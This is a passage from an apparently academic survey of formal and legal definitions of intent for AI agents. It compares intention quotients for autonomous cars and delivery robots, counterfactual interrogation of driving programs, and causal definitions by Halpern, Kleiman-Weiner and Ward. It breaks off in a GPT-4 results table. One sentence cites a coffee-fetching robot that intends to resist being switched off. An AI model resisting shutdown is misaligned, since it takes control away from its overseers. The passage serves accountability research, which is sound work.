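The requirement also does not hide all evidence of caution. If a car would brake as soon as it saw the pedestrian, its reach probability is already low at the start of the trace, even though the trace leads to a collision. The requirement has more effect with the distance method, because it removes nearby traces in which the car swerves or stops in time.

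### Choosing scenarios and deciding when to stop

The analyst must also choose which of the possible traces to use. Cano Córdoba and colleagues let the analyst favour traces with a high scope. Since the scope does not depend on the agent's policy, this doesn't directly favour either verdict, but it weakens the scope threshold. If a street is so icy that no driver could have prevented the collision, the original trace has a scope close to 0, but the average scope will still pass the threshold if the analyst adds enough traces from dry streets.

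Cano Córdoba and colleagues say that they sampled uniformly from the ranges in the traffic study, but the reported scopes are hard to reconcile with this. If every trace counts equally, the first five added traces had an average scope of (6 · 0.33 − 0.18) / 5 = 0.36. The same calculation gives about 0.57 for each of the next three batches. Under uniform sampling, all batches should have about the same average. The standard deviations between runs are only 0.01 to 0.03, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences. The set of 100 traces used for the reckless driver has a higher scope still, at 0.64. A selection that increasingly favoured high scopes would produce this pattern, but neither version of the study mentions one.

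If all the added traces had been like the first five, the average scope could never have reached 0.5, and the loop would have ended without a verdict on the hostile driver. A single batch of traces like the later ones would have been enough.

The chosen ranges have a similar influence. Uniform sampling makes careless pedestrians as common as careful ones and removes the truck in half the scenarios, regardless of how often these conditions occur on real streets. An analyst who slightly varied only the slipperiness would get traces much closer to the accident, but they would probably have too little scope.

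By the end of the loop, the accident has little influence on the result, which depends mostly on how the car's policy would behave on other versions of the street. The accident is one of 21 traces, so it contributes about 5% of the quotient if all traces count equally. If they are weighted by scope, it contributes 0.18 / (21 · 0.50), or less than 2%.

The stopping rule also raises the chance of wrongly finding evidence of intentional behaviour, because the loop checks the thresholds after every batch and stops as soon as the averages pass them. Suppose an agent's quotient is 0.72 on the original trace and averages 0.72 over all possible scenarios, with a standard deviation of 0.15 between scenarios, and that the scope is always sufficient and all traces count equally. The right result is "not enough evidence", since 0.72 is below 0.75. If the analyst generated 99 scenarios and checked only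 once, the average would reach 0.75 by chance about 2% of the time (assuming a normal distribution). After five scenarios, it would do so about 30% of the time. Because the loop checks at that point and again after later batches, it would give the wrong result in at least 30% of cases.

Fixing the total number of scenarios in advance or using stricter thresholds for the early checks would avoid this. The problem probably didn't affect the hostile driver's quotient, which was well above 0.75 and varied little between runs. It is more serious for agents whose quotient lies near a threshold.

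### Questioning the program itself

In *'Put the Car on the Stand'*, Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023) also ask what an agent would do in other circumstances, but they do not use an MDP. The group includes Cano Córdoba and several of his co-authors on the traffic study. Their tool, soid, examines the decision-making program and its logs, and needs no model of the road or of other drivers.

The investigator begins with a moment in the logs, such as the one when the car entered an intersection, and changes some of the program's inputs. A program called a symbolic execution engine then runs the code with symbols in place of the inputs that may vary. For each path through the code, it records which inputs lead there and what the program decides. The result is a logical formula that covers every scenario the investigator has allowed. A solver, which is a program that searches for values that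 make such a formula true, uses it to answer two kinds of counterfactual question:

- A *might* question asks whether the car would act in a certain way in at least one of the scenarios. If so, the solver returns an example.
- A *would* question asks whether it would act that way in all of them. If not, the solver returns a counterexample.

The set of scenarios excludes the actual situation, so it cannot determine the answer. The investigator uses each answer to choose the next question, much as a lawyer does when examining a witness, and decides when to stop.

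Judson and colleagues test this on a simulated crash. A car without the right of way sees another car signalling a right turn and enters the intersection. The other car goes straight instead, and they collide. The first car may have reasonably assumed that the other would turn, been indifferent to the risk, or been looking for an opportunity to crash, for example to commit insurance fraud. Judson and colleagues point out that the reasonable car and the one looking for a crash could give the same explanation, that going straight probably wouldn't cause a crash and would bring the car closer to its goal.

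They trained one car of each kind by reinforcement learning. The *standard* car received a large penalty for crashes and a reward for speed. The *impatient* car was rewarded only for speed. The *pathological* car received a large reward for crashes and a small one for speed, so that it would not simply stand still. The answers included the following:

| Question | Standard | Impatient | Pathological |
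|---|---|---|---|
| Did the car move? | yes | yes | yes |
| Would it have moved whatever the other car signalled? | no | yes | yes |
| Would it have moved whatever the other car signalled, and wherever it was within a certain range? | no | yes | no |

The turn signal distinguishes the standard car from the other two, and adding the other car's position distinguishes the impatient car from the pathological one. To detect a car that is trying to crash, Judson and colleagues also propose a more direct question, which is whether the car would have waited, perhaps to lure the other car into its path, if it had arrived first and the other car had not been signalling a turn.

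Unlike the evidence loop, soid doesn't sample. If the symbolic execution is correct, an answer to a "would" question holds for every scenario in the range, so there is no sampling error and no reason to favour some scenarios over others. This takes computing time, especially for quantities that vary continuously. The question about signals took about 8 seconds per car, while those that also varied the position took between two and five minutes.

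The tool also leaves the past as it was and lets the investigator change the situation only at the chosen moment, which avoids constructing a whole trace that the agent might never have produced. Judson and colleagues compare this to waving a magic wand. The changed situation may still be one the car would never have reached, but the answer concerns only its decision there.

However, soid cannot determine how much that decision mattered. It holds the surroundings fixed while the program decides, so it does not calculate whether moving made a crash more likely or what the best and worst alternatives were. Of the poster's two questions, it addresses only the one about other circumstances. It also requires a deterministic program, whereas the MDP-based definitions also cover agents that randomise.

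Judson and colleagues leave the final judgement to the investigator, who has to work out beforehand which answers to expect for a reasonable, an impatient or a pathological car. Even then, another explanation may fit the same answers. For example, a car that fails to detect turn signals because of a software fault would also move regardless of the other car's signal. An investigator who also had an MDP of the intersection could use soid to find circumstances in which the car changes its decision, then use the MDP to calculate how much that change affects the probability of a crash.

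## Non-intentional behaviour: avoidance, indifference, negligence and accident

Cano Córdoba and colleagues open their paper by saying that accountability requires distinguishing between intentional outcomes, negligent designs and actual accidents. Their definitions also have three verdicts, but intentional behaviour, non-intentional behaviour and the range in between correspond poorly to intentional outcomes, accidents and negligence, respectively. One reason is that a low quotient means something more specific than a lack of intention.

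### Avoidance

An agent may aim to stay out of the target set. Its probability of doing so is 1 − P_π. The policy most likely to avoid the set is the one least likely to reach it, so the highest probability of avoidance is 1 − P_min and the lowest is 1 − P_max. The scope of agency for avoidance is therefore

(1 − P_min) − (1 − P_max) = P_max − P_min,

the same as for reaching the set. The quotient for avoidance is

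((1 − P_π) − (1 − P_max)) / (P_max − P_min) = (P_max − P_π) / (P_max − P_min) = 1 − ρ_π.

Cano Córdoba proves both results in his thesis. They also hold for traces because each state has the same weight in both calculations. For example, the delivery robot that goes near and slow has a quotient of 0.077 for breaking the vase and 0.923 for keeping it intact.

With thresholds of 0.25 and 0.75, evidence of non-intentional behaviour towards breaking the vase is the same finding as evidence of intentional behaviour towards keeping it intact. A low quotient means that the agent behaved much as it would have if it had been trying to avoid the outcome. "Non-intentional" is much weaker in ordinary English, where it also applies to someone who steps on an ant without noticing, even though they weren't trying to avoid it.

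The two findings coincide only if the thresholds add up to 1. Suppose an analyst lowers δ_L to 0.1 to be more careful about clearing agents, but leaves δ_U at 0.75. Given enough scope, a robot with a quotient of 0.2 then shows evidence of intending to keep the vase intact, but not enough evidence of non-intentional behaviour towards breaking it.

A low quotient, like a high one, can be a coincidence. A robot that takes a wide route around the vase because the floor is smoother there has a quotient of 0 in s0, even if it has never detected the vase.

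### Indifference

An agent is indifferent to an event if the event plays no part in its choices. Its quotient then depends on how likely its other aims happen to make the event. For example, a robot that optimises only for time goes near and fast and scores 1, while one that optimises only for battery use might go near and slow and score 0.077.

An agent with no aims need not score 0.5. A robot that tosses a fair coin to choose its action in both states has a quotient of (0.2 + 0.3) / 1.3, or about 0.38. This number also depends on how the analyst lists the actions. If "fast" appears twice, as "fast with lights on" and "fast with lights off", a robot that picks among the three actions in s1 at random scores 0.5.

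Cano Córdoba suggests that negligence and recklessness produce intermediate quotients, especially in counterfactual scenarios. He argues that an intentionally harmful driver would wait until the pedestrian was vulnerable, whereas a reckless or negligent one would not care what the pedestrian was doing.

As an invented example, suppose a cat in the room chases slow robots, so that going slow past the vase now breaks it with probability 0.8 and going fast with probability 0.2. The robot that wants to break the vase switches to slow and still scores 1 in s1. The robot that wants to save time keeps going fast and scores 0. Averaged over s1 with and without the cat, the first robot scores 1 and the second scores 0.5.

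The method needs scenarios in which the agent's usual behaviour happens to be safe. Without the cat, it could not distinguish the two robots. A middling average can also have other explanations. A robot that chooses its speed by coin toss scores 0.5 too, and a hostile agent with poor aim might do the same. The individual scores distinguish the coin-tossing robot, which scores 0.5 in both rooms, from the hurried robot, which scores 1 in one and 0 in the other. The reckless driver's 0.53 in the traffic study is consistent with indifference but does not establish it.

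### What the verdicts identify

Behaviour can be judged intentional even when the agent did not intend the outcome. Cano Córdoba gives the example of a car that misreads 30 km/h speed limit signs as 80. In a 30 km/h zone it accelerates to 80, so it shows evidence of intending to speed there, although its internal workings would show that it was only trying to drive at the limit. He accepts this result, arguing that for other road users such speeding is a systematic flaw and "functionally equivalent" to intentional speeding.

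This is reasonable for judging how dangerous the car is. However, the equivalence holds only for an agent with the odd aim of speeding only in 30 km/h zones. An investigator could rule out a general aim of speeding by replacing the sign with a 50 km/h one. The remedy also differs, because the manufacturer has to repair the car's camera system rather than its goals.

An accident can receive one of two verdicts. If a careful driver had a good chance of preventing the collision but was unlucky, the quotient is low and the scope may be high enough for a verdict of non-intentional behaviour. If the road was so icy that nobody could have prevented the collision, the scope is close to 0 and the verdict on the original trace is "not enough evidence", even though this is the purest kind of accident.

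Negligent design is the hardest to identify because it concerns the people who built the agent. If a manufacturer fits weak brakes and the car's software does everything possible with them to avoid a pedestrian, the quotient is 0, because the comparison class contains only other ways of driving the same car. For the case study, the paper's abstract claims that the method can distinguish "intentional" from "accidental" collisions, which is narrower than its claim for the project as a whole.

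### Legal grades of fault

Criminal law divides the ground between intention and accident more finely. The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, defines four grades of fault. For a result such as a death or a broken vase, they are:

- **Purpose:** causing the result is the person's "conscious object".
- **Knowledge:** the person is aware that their conduct is "practically certain" to cause it.
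- **Recklessness:** the person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it.
- **Negligence:** the person should be aware of such a risk, but is not.

Recklessness and negligence also require a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would have behaved in the same situation. If a statute requires one grade of fault, proof of a higher grade is enough. For some offences, the legislature can remove the fault requirement.

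*Stated Culpability Requirements* (England, 2022) reports that twenty-five US states have provisions influenced by these definitions. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *General requirements of culpability*, for example, keeps the four grades but uses "intentionally" instead of "purposely".

The *Model Penal Code* also counts a conditional purpose as a purpose, unless the condition removes the harm the law is meant to prevent. This rule suits policies, which consist of conditional instructions. The hostile driver in the traffic study was meant to hit the pedestrian only if an opportunity arose, a condition that would not excuse a human driver.

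### Direct and oblique intent in algorithms

*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) adapts such legal concepts to software, drawing mainly on English and American law. An agent *directly intends* a result if it could have acted differently, can observe or infer the result, foresees that its action can cause the result, and has the result as its aim. The aim can be explicit, meaning that the agent wants the result, or implicit, which requires only that the agent had an alternative it thought less likely to cause the result.

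Ashton defends the implicit version as a description of what courts do, since they cannot observe a defendant's thoughts. Someone who points a gun they know is loaded at another person's head and pulls the trigger can hardly deny that their aim was to harm that person.

But the clause covers far more than such cases. The robot that goes near and slow breaks the vase with probability 0.2, and going wide would have reduced this to 0.1. If the robot knows these figures, then under the clause it directly intends to break the vase. If the agent's estimates are correct, any quotient above 0 is enough, whereas the perfect-information definition of Cano Córdoba and colleagues requires a quotient of 1. Almost every driver who leaves home would directly intend to have a collision, because almost all of them have a safer alternative. Ashton recognises this problem when the clause is used as a rule for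 controlling agents, and notes that a very safe car might never leave the garage. The clause has the same defect as a definition of intent, because it leaves little room for recklessness.

A person can also be guilty of murder in English law without aiming to kill. In a standard example, a man puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance, knowing that the passengers will almost certainly die if it explodes. Lawyers call this *oblique intent*, and it roughly corresponds to knowledge in the American scheme.

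The example becomes harder if the bomb is unreliable. In *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), Ashton gives it a 1.5% chance of exploding. The deaths are then unlikely, but they are certain if the plan succeeds. His definition therefore sets a threshold C and finds oblique intent if either

P(side effect | action) > C or P(side effect | action, intended result) > C.

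Here the probabilities are 0.015 and 1, so the second condition holds. If the bomber's only alternative was to go shopping, which would have killed nobody, his scope of agency is 0.015. On these facts alone, Cano Córdoba and colleagues' definitions give the verdict "not enough evidence".

Not every foreseen harm is obliquely intended. Ashton cites a father who throws his child from a burning house, knowing that the fall will cause serious injury but that the fire would kill the child. A person who acts to prevent a result should not count as obliquely intending it. The quotient gives a sensible answer if the event is the child's death. If staying inside is certain to kill the child and the fall kills with probability 0.3, throwing the child has a quotient of 0 and a scope of 0.7. But if the analyst defines the event as an injury from a fall, the quotient is 1.

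### The robot in a hurry

Suppose the delivery robot goes near and fast only to save time. It breaks the vase with probability 0.8. The wide route would have lowered this to 0.1 but taken six minutes longer. The robot's quotient is 1. The law does not apply these grades to robots, but we can still work out which would fit a person who behaved the same way.

| Grade | Does it fit? | What the analyst needs besides the quotient |
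|---|---|---|
| purpose | no, the object is to save time | the actual aim |
| knowledge | no, 0.8 is not practically certain | the raw risk and the actor's own estimate of it |
| recklessness | probably, if the actor knew of the risk | the raw risk, the actor's awareness, the severity of the harm and the cost of the safer option |
| negligence | probably, if the actor did not know but should have | the same facts about risk, severity and cost, and what a reasonable actor would have foreseen |

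The quotient doesn't measure the raw risk, only where it lies between the lowest and highest possible probabilities. A robot that breaks a sturdy vase with probability 0.08, where the possible range is 0.01 to 0.08, scores 1. A robot that rams the vase and is certain to break it also scores 1, where the possible range is 0.1 to 1. Only the second robot acts with knowledge that the vase will break. Scope separates these cases to some extent, but it measures the difference between the highest and lowest probabilities, not the risk itself. It is 0.1 both for a range of 0 to 0.1 and for a range of 0.9 to 1.

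Whether a risk is justifiable depends on what the agent gains by taking it. If the parcel contains medicine that somebody needs within five minutes, going near and fast may be right, since it takes four minutes and the wide route takes ten. It probably isn't right if the parcel contains a magazine, although the reach probabilities are the same. An analyst could exclude the wide route from the comparison class when the parcel is urgent, but would then be judging whether the risk is justified before calculating anything. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure of blameworthiness, which reduces blame to account for the cost of each alternative, comes closer to what recklessness and negligence require.

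Severity matters as well. Ashton points out that a 0.5% chance of killing someone is far more serious than the same chance of breaking a window, so no single level of risk can mark the limit of reasonable behaviour. He adds that automation turns small risks into large ones by repeating them. If a robot has a 0.5% chance of breaking something on each delivery, the chance of at least one breakage in a thousand independent deliveries is over 99%.

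Foresight makes the most difference to the grade. Three robots might all move fast near a vase, where the first wants to break it, the second knows the risk but wants to save time, and the third has no representation of vases. Their quotients and scopes are identical, but the first acts with purpose, the second is probably reckless, and the third could be negligent at most.

Both purpose and knowledge depend on what the person believed. In 1960, however, the House of Lords held in *DPP v Smith* that people intend the natural consequences of their actions, as a reasonable person would judge them. According to Ashton, English law soon abandoned this test because it blurred the line between murder and manslaughter. The quotient resembles the abandoned test because it uses the probabilities in the analyst's model rather than the agent's own estimates. If the police had secretly sold the plane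 bomber a dud, he could still be guilty of attempted murder, but the scope would be 0 because the bomb can't explode in an accurate model.

Foresight should be easier to establish in software than in people, because an investigator can inspect a program but not a mind. Ashton notes that model-free reinforcement learning is an important exception, because the agent learns which actions earn high reward without explicitly predicting their outcomes. A robot trained this way may contain no estimate of the risk to the vase, so an investigator would have to ask what its designers knew.

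### Fault in the people behind the agent

Civil law defines negligence differently. In the United Kingdom, according to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), it requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and harm and loss resulting from the breach. The harm must also have been foreseeable, which makes it difficult to hold users liable for what their AI agents do. Someone who tells an agent to send an email can foresee that it will open the email program, but may not foresee it completing a task in a more unusual way. The paper predicts that negligence claims will become more relevant as the dangers of such agents become better known.

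Designers face a similar test. According to *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), they are negligent only if they acted irresponsibly in light of harms that were both foreseeable and preventable. Reach probabilities can help assess whether a harm was preventable, since the difference P_π − P_min, which is 0.7 for the hurried robot, measures how much risk another policy would have removed. It does not show whether the designers could have found that policy with reasonable effort, or whether they had reason to expect the robot to encounter vases.

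Finding that the agent acted intentionally does not settle the matter either. Ashton observes that this might be evidence of what the owner or designer knew, particularly if they had access to a test for intent and did not use it. But the usual rule for people who help or encourage a crime requires someone else to commit one. Software cannot commit crimes, so the rule does not cover an owner who merely knew that the software was likely to do harm.

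### One input to an inquiry

The best defence of the quotient is that it can be used alongside other evidence. Cano Córdoba presents his method as part of an accountability process and acknowledges that it may classify negligent or faulty systems as intentional. Courts already combine evidence from different experts, so one witness could supply the reach probabilities, another the value of the vase, and a third the records of what the designers tested.

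*AUDITA* (2026) makes this division of labour explicit in its proposed method for auditing harm caused by several autonomous systems. After a causal analysis, the method records separate findings on duty, breach, causation and harm. Its verdict is an input for courts, insurers and regulators, who decide how to apportion liability. Separate findings can show that an agent breached a duty without contributing to the harm, which a single score could not.

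This defence answers the complaint that the quotient leaves things out. It works less well for the verdicts, because "intentional" is already a term for a degree of fault. Cano Córdoba and colleagues favour a stricter standard for manufacturers whose agents do harm intentionally. If the verdict determines which standard applies, the manufacturer of the hurried robot faces the stricter one, even though the robot was not aiming to break the vase. An expert could avoid this by reporting instead that the robot had a 0.8 chance of breaking the vase and could have reduced it to 0.1 by taking six minutes longer.

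## Telling aims and means from side effects

The robot in a hurry and a robot that wants the vase broken both have a quotient of 1 for breaking it. Such ties are normal when the result of each action is certain. An agent then scores 1 for everything that it brings about and could have avoided, whether that is its goal, a step towards the goal, or a by-product it has no interest in.

### Why every avoidable outcome scores 1

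Suppose that every action has only one possible result and that the agent's policy is deterministic. From its starting state s, the agent then follows a single path. Let T be any set of states that this path enters but that some other policy in the comparison class avoids. P_π(s) is 1 because the path enters T, P_max(s) is 1 because no probability is higher, and P_min(s) is 0 because one policy avoids T. Therefore

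σ(s) = 1 − 0 = 1 and ρ_π(s) = (1 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 1.

The quotient for the whole path up to T is also 1, since P_π equals P_max in every state along it. If the class contains all policies, the scope stays at 1 while the agent can still avoid T, then drops to 0.

For example, in a building where nothing happens by chance, the delivery robot presses a button to open a door. The noise wakes a cat, and the robot drives through and delivers the parcel. It could have stayed where it was. The open door is a means, waking the cat is a side effect and the delivery is the goal, but all three have a quotient and a scope of 1 at the start.

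A little randomness hardly changes this. If the agent reaches T with probability at least 0.95, and some other policy reaches it with probability at most 0.05, the scope is at least 0.9 and the quotient is at least 0.9 / 0.95, or about 0.947.

A more sophisticated formula using the same information would not help. Suppose a courier robot's reward depends only on time. Going near and fast is worth −3 (for three minutes), near and slow −6, and wide −10. A saboteur robot receives 10 if the vase breaks and loses 1 for going near it. With the same probabilities as before, going near and fast is worth 0.8 · 10 − 1 = 7, near and slow 0.2 · 10 − 1 = 1, and wide 0.1 · 10 = 1. Both robots go near and fast, so they have the same policy in the same MDP. Any measure calculated from the MDP, the policy and the target set must therefore give them the same score.

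### Fixing the outcome

The robots differ in what they would do if they could no longer affect whether the vase breaks. Suppose somebody hidden in the room makes sure that the vase breaks exactly when a near, fast pass would have broken it, so that it breaks with probability 0.8 whichever route the robot takes.

| | near, fast | near, slow | wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| courier, normally | −3 | −6 | −10 |
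| courier, breakage fixed | −3 | −6 | −10 |
| saboteur, normally | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| saboteur, breakage fixed | 7 | 7 | 8 |

The saboteur now prefers to go wide, because this saves the cost of 1 and the vase is just as likely to break. The courier still goes near and fast. Breaking the vase was therefore the saboteur's reason for its choice, but not the courier's.

The same test works for the robot with the door, if pressing the button and driving each slightly reduce its reward. If the door were going to open anyway, the robot would not press the button. If the parcel were going to arrive anyway, the robot would stay where it was. If the cat were going to wake up anyway, the robot would act no differently. So the robot intends to open the door and deliver the parcel, but not to wake the cat.

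### Intending to affect and intending to bring about

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner turn this idea into a definition in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. They use causal models, in which an equation determines each variable's value from other variables. An intervention replaces one of these equations with a fixed value and leaves the rest unchanged. The agent has a utility function and assigns probabilities to the models and circumstances it considers possible.

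Their definition has to handle agents with several reasons. In one of their examples, Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella are about to have lunch. Suppose he gains 100 from Rufus's death and nothing from Sibella's. He would have no reason to plant the bomb if Rufus were going to die anyway, but he would still have one if Sibella were, so he intends only Rufus's death. If he instead gains 50 from each death, he would still plant the bomb to kill one of them even if the other were going to die anyway. Treating one death at a time as fixed would then wrongly imply that he intended neither.

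Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore allow the analyst to fix several variables together. An agent that does a *intends to affect* the variables O if O is part of a set O′ that meets two conditions:

- Some alternative a′ from a reference set REF(a) would be at least as good as a if the variables in O′ took the values they would have had under a. In symbols, E[u(a)] ≤ E[u(a′, with O′ as under a)].
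- No smaller part of O′ is enough to achieve this.

In the second version of the story, O′ contains both deaths, so Louis intends to affect both. The second condition excludes side effects. In the first version, Rufus's death is enough on its own, so a set that also contains Sibella's death is not minimal.

However, the definition does not account for how much each reason matters. Suppose the courier gains 1 if the vase breaks. Going near and fast is now worth −3 + 0.8 = −2.2. If travel time alone were fixed at three minutes for every route, going slow would be worth −2.8 and going wide −2.9, both still worse. All routes become equally good only if the breakage is fixed too. The minimal set therefore contains both time and breakage, so under the definition the courier intends to affect the vase, although it would have gone near and fast without the bonus.

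An agent that intends to affect a variable does not necessarily intend the value that results. A surgeon who removes part of a patient's lung to treat cancer intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient to die, even if the patient does. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that an agent *intends to bring about* O = o if it intends to affect O, considers o possible under its action, and expects no other possible value of O to give it higher utility.

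This last requirement works less well when chance plays a large part. As they point out, it implies that someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win the top prize. They suggest that "hopes" would be a better word, and that it might then make sense to count all reasonably good outcomes, not just the best one.

### The choice of alternatives and variables

The reference set plays a similar role to the comparison class, and changing it can also change the result. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a philanthropist can support 5 schools and 4 clinics, support 2 schools and 5 clinics, or do nothing. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him, and running either programme costs 1. He chooses the first, which is worth 8 after the cost.

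If the reference set contains both alternatives, he intends to affect only the schools. With 5 schools guaranteed, the second programme would be worth 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, so the schools alone are enough to change his mind. If his action is compared only with doing nothing, neither the schools (worth 5) nor the clinics (worth 4) are enough on their own, but together they are worth 9, so he intends to affect both, which seems right. An earlier version of the theory, by Kleiman-Weiner and others, compared the agent's action with every alternative and could not avoid the first result.

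Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest using a default action, such as doing nothing, and perhaps also the action society regards as right. These choices are reasonable, but a prosecutor and a defendant could easily disagree about them.

Which outcomes count as intended also depends on which variables the model includes. In the *loop* version of the trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley onto a side track, where it hits one man. The collision stops the trolley before it can reach five other people. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the man's death, the person who pulls the lever intends the collision but not the death, because the death alone would not stop the trolley. If one variable stands for both, the person intends the death too.

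Formal measures of *goal-directedness*, the degree to which a system's behaviour serves a goal, face a related problem. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) considers a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. Even people who agree on working definitions of cheese and intention still have to settle what counts as *wanting* cheese. In the vase example, an analyst would have to decide whether "the robot hits the vase" and "the vase breaks" are separate variables before asking which of them the saboteur intends.

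### Intentionally causing an outcome

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, revise this definition so that it identifies particular outcomes in particular circumstances. Their models have three kinds of variables: those the agent decides, those that represent its utility, and all others. A *setting* specifies how every chance event turns out, so a setting and a policy together determine the value of every variable. The models have only one decision, but that decision can be the choice of a whole policy for an MDP.

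An agent with policy π *intentionally causes* the outcome of O in a setting e if three conditions hold:

1. O is part of a set of variables Y. Each variable in Y has its own set of settings, and e belongs to the sets for all the variables in O.
2. Some alternative policy in the reference set would be at least as good as π if each variable in Y took the value it has under π, but only in the settings that belong to that variable.
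3. This would no longer be true if any variable or setting were left out.

To see how the settings matter, suppose the roll of a ten-sided die determines how fragile the vase is. Going fast breaks it on rolls of 1 to 8, going slow on 1 or 2, and going wide only on 1. This gives the usual probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1.

The saboteur values going near and fast at 7 and going wide at 1. Each additional roll on which the vase breaks is worth 0.1 · 10 = 1 to it, so going wide would be as good if the vase also broke on six more rolls. Any six of the seven rolls from 2 to 8 will do, so each of these rolls belongs to a minimal set. A roll of 1 doesn't, because the vase would break on the wide route as well. Using near and slow as the alternative adds no new rolls, because it requires all of rolls 3 to 8. The saboteur therefore intentionally breaks the vase on rolls of 2 to 8, but not on a roll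 of 1.

The courier never intentionally breaks the vase. Fixing the travel time at three minutes is enough to make the other routes as good as the one the courier takes, so the vase is not part of any minimal set.

On rolls of 9 and 10, the vase survives the saboteur's attempt. One of Ashton's requirements for a definition of intent is that intent should not depend on success. Ward and colleagues say their definition meets this requirement because it depends on the agent's beliefs about the world, not on the world itself. But "intentionally causes" applies only to outcomes that occur under the agent's policy. To show that the saboteur attempted to break the vase on a roll of 9, an investigator would have to point to the other rolls.

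Their definition does meet another of Ashton's requirements, that an agent intends the necessary means to its ends. Ward and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that fetches coffee by getting beans, operating an espresso machine and resisting attempts to switch it off. Under the definition, the robot intends each step because it would skip that step if it were going to happen anyway. For this to work, the reference set must include policies that skip just one step. If the only alternative were doing nothing, guaranteeing the beans would not improve it, since the robot would still have no coffee.

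The definition covers only direct intent. Ashton's definition of oblique intent, which covers foreseen side effects, does not require the agent's utility function.

### Causation and influence

Ward and colleagues prove that an agent that intentionally causes an outcome must also be an actual cause of it, at least in the agent's own model of the world. The third condition excludes any setting where the alternative policy leads to the same outcome, because fixing the outcome there would make no difference. An agent therefore cannot intentionally cause an outcome that would be the same under every policy, such as the broken vase on a roll of 1.

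Suppose the saboteur knows it has an accomplice, a second robot that is certain to break the vase if the saboteur goes wide. The saboteur then cannot intentionally cause the breakage in any setting, because the vase would break there without it. Breaking the vase also no longer gives it a reason to go near, because going wide is now worth 10 to it and going near and fast only 7. If it goes near anyway, it must have some other reason, or it is not choosing rationally.

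Ward and colleagues criticise Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intending to bring about an outcome because it doesn't guarantee this link to causation. They give the example of a recommendation algorithm that shows a user addictive content to keep them watching for as long as possible. Occasionally, the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best outcome for the algorithm but one it can't influence. The definition requires an intended outcome to be the best possible one, so it implies that the algorithm intends only the viewing by a sleeping user, and not the ordinary viewing that explains its choice. Counting all reasonably good outcomes as intended would include the ordinary viewing, but it would not exclude the viewing by a sleeping user.

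The two definitions are otherwise close. Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intends to affect a variable under the older definition, then under theirs it intentionally causes at least one of that variable's outcomes.

The new definition also requires information that an MDP does not contain. The single die is only one way to obtain the three probabilities. If each route had its own independent roll, the transition probabilities would be the same, but the vase would break on all three routes with probability 0.8 · 0.2 · 0.1 = 0.016 instead of 0.1. An MDP is thus enough to calculate that the saboteur would switch to the wide route if the breakage were fixed, but not to determine whether it intentionally caused the breakage on a particular day.

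A diagram of the causal model is sometimes enough to rule out intention. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a chain of causal arrows runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. The courier's diagram has no arrow from the vase to its utility, so the courier can't have broken the vase intentionally. When such a chain exists, intention is possible but not certain. If shards on the floor delayed the courier by a minute, the diagram would contain the chain, but the courier would have even less reason to break the vase.

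The condition on the diagram is also the condition for *instrumental control incentives*, which Everitt and others introduced in 2021 to describe when an optimal agent has something to gain or lose from its influence over a variable. Ward and colleagues see this as evidence that their definition captures instrumental goals, which an agent pursues as a means to something else.

### Inferring intention from changes in behaviour

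All of this depends on knowing the agent's utility function and beliefs. For cases where they are unknown, Ward and colleagues propose a behavioural definition that needs only a *policy oracle*, which gives the policy the agent would adopt under any intervention on its environment. The agent behaviourally intends an outcome if its policy changes when that outcome is fixed. As before, the outcome may have to be fixed together with others, and the set of variables and settings must be minimal.

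They prove that this definition is equivalent to the one based on utility if two assumptions hold:

- The agent is *robustly optimal*, meaning that it maximises expected utility under every possible intervention.
- It sticks to its original policy instead of an alternative only if the original is strictly better.

The proof relies on the fact that fixing outcomes at the values they have under π changes nothing for an agent that keeps following π. If an optimal agent switches to another policy once the outcomes are fixed, the new policy must be at least as good as π with those outcomes fixed, and so at least as good as π was originally. This is the second condition in the definition of intentionally causing an outcome. Conversely, if fixing the outcomes makes an alternative better than π, an optimal agent switches. If the alternative is only equally good, the agent switches because of the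 second assumption.

The second assumption matters even in the vase example. If the saboteur faced no penalty for going near, every route would be worth 8 once the breakage was held fixed. A saboteur that kept going near and fast out of habit would then look just like the courier.

Ward and colleagues acknowledge that a very broad range of systems could count as having intentions under the behavioural definition, since it requires only that they adapt. A thermostat, for example, meets the definition because it would stop heating if the room were going to be warm anyway. Ward and colleagues consider the definition more appropriate for systems that more closely resemble rational agents.

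### CoinRun and GPT-4

Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural definition to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to avoid obstacles and collect a coin. Agents trained only on levels with the coin at the right-hand end run to the end and ignore a coin placed elsewhere. When the experimenters put the coin directly in front of such an agent, guaranteeing that the agent would get it, the agent still ran to the end. Getting the coin was therefore not its reason for running there. Agents trained with coins in many places change course when a coin is put directly in front of them, so they count as intending to get it.

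The first of these conclusions is weaker than it sounds. An agent with two reasons for running to the end, one of them the coin, might still run there if the coin were guaranteed, just as Louis would still plant his bomb if one of the deaths were certain. To rule this out, an analyst would have to fix the coin in combination with other variables. Twenty variables have over a million combinations, and Ward and colleagues call a complete check infeasible. They claim only that the coin was not a sufficient reason on its own. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect the same difficulty for their definition, but note that it is manageable if only a few outcomes affect the agent's utility.

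The 2024 paper also includes demonstrations with GPT-4, a language model that later ones have long since replaced. To fix an outcome, Ward and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt and checked whether the meaning of the reply changed. They show a single exchange for each condition:

| Situation | Outcome fixed | Change in the reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| user may be having a heart attack and asks about aspirin | an ambulance is on its way | recommends aspirin instead of telling the user to call for help | intended the user to seek help |
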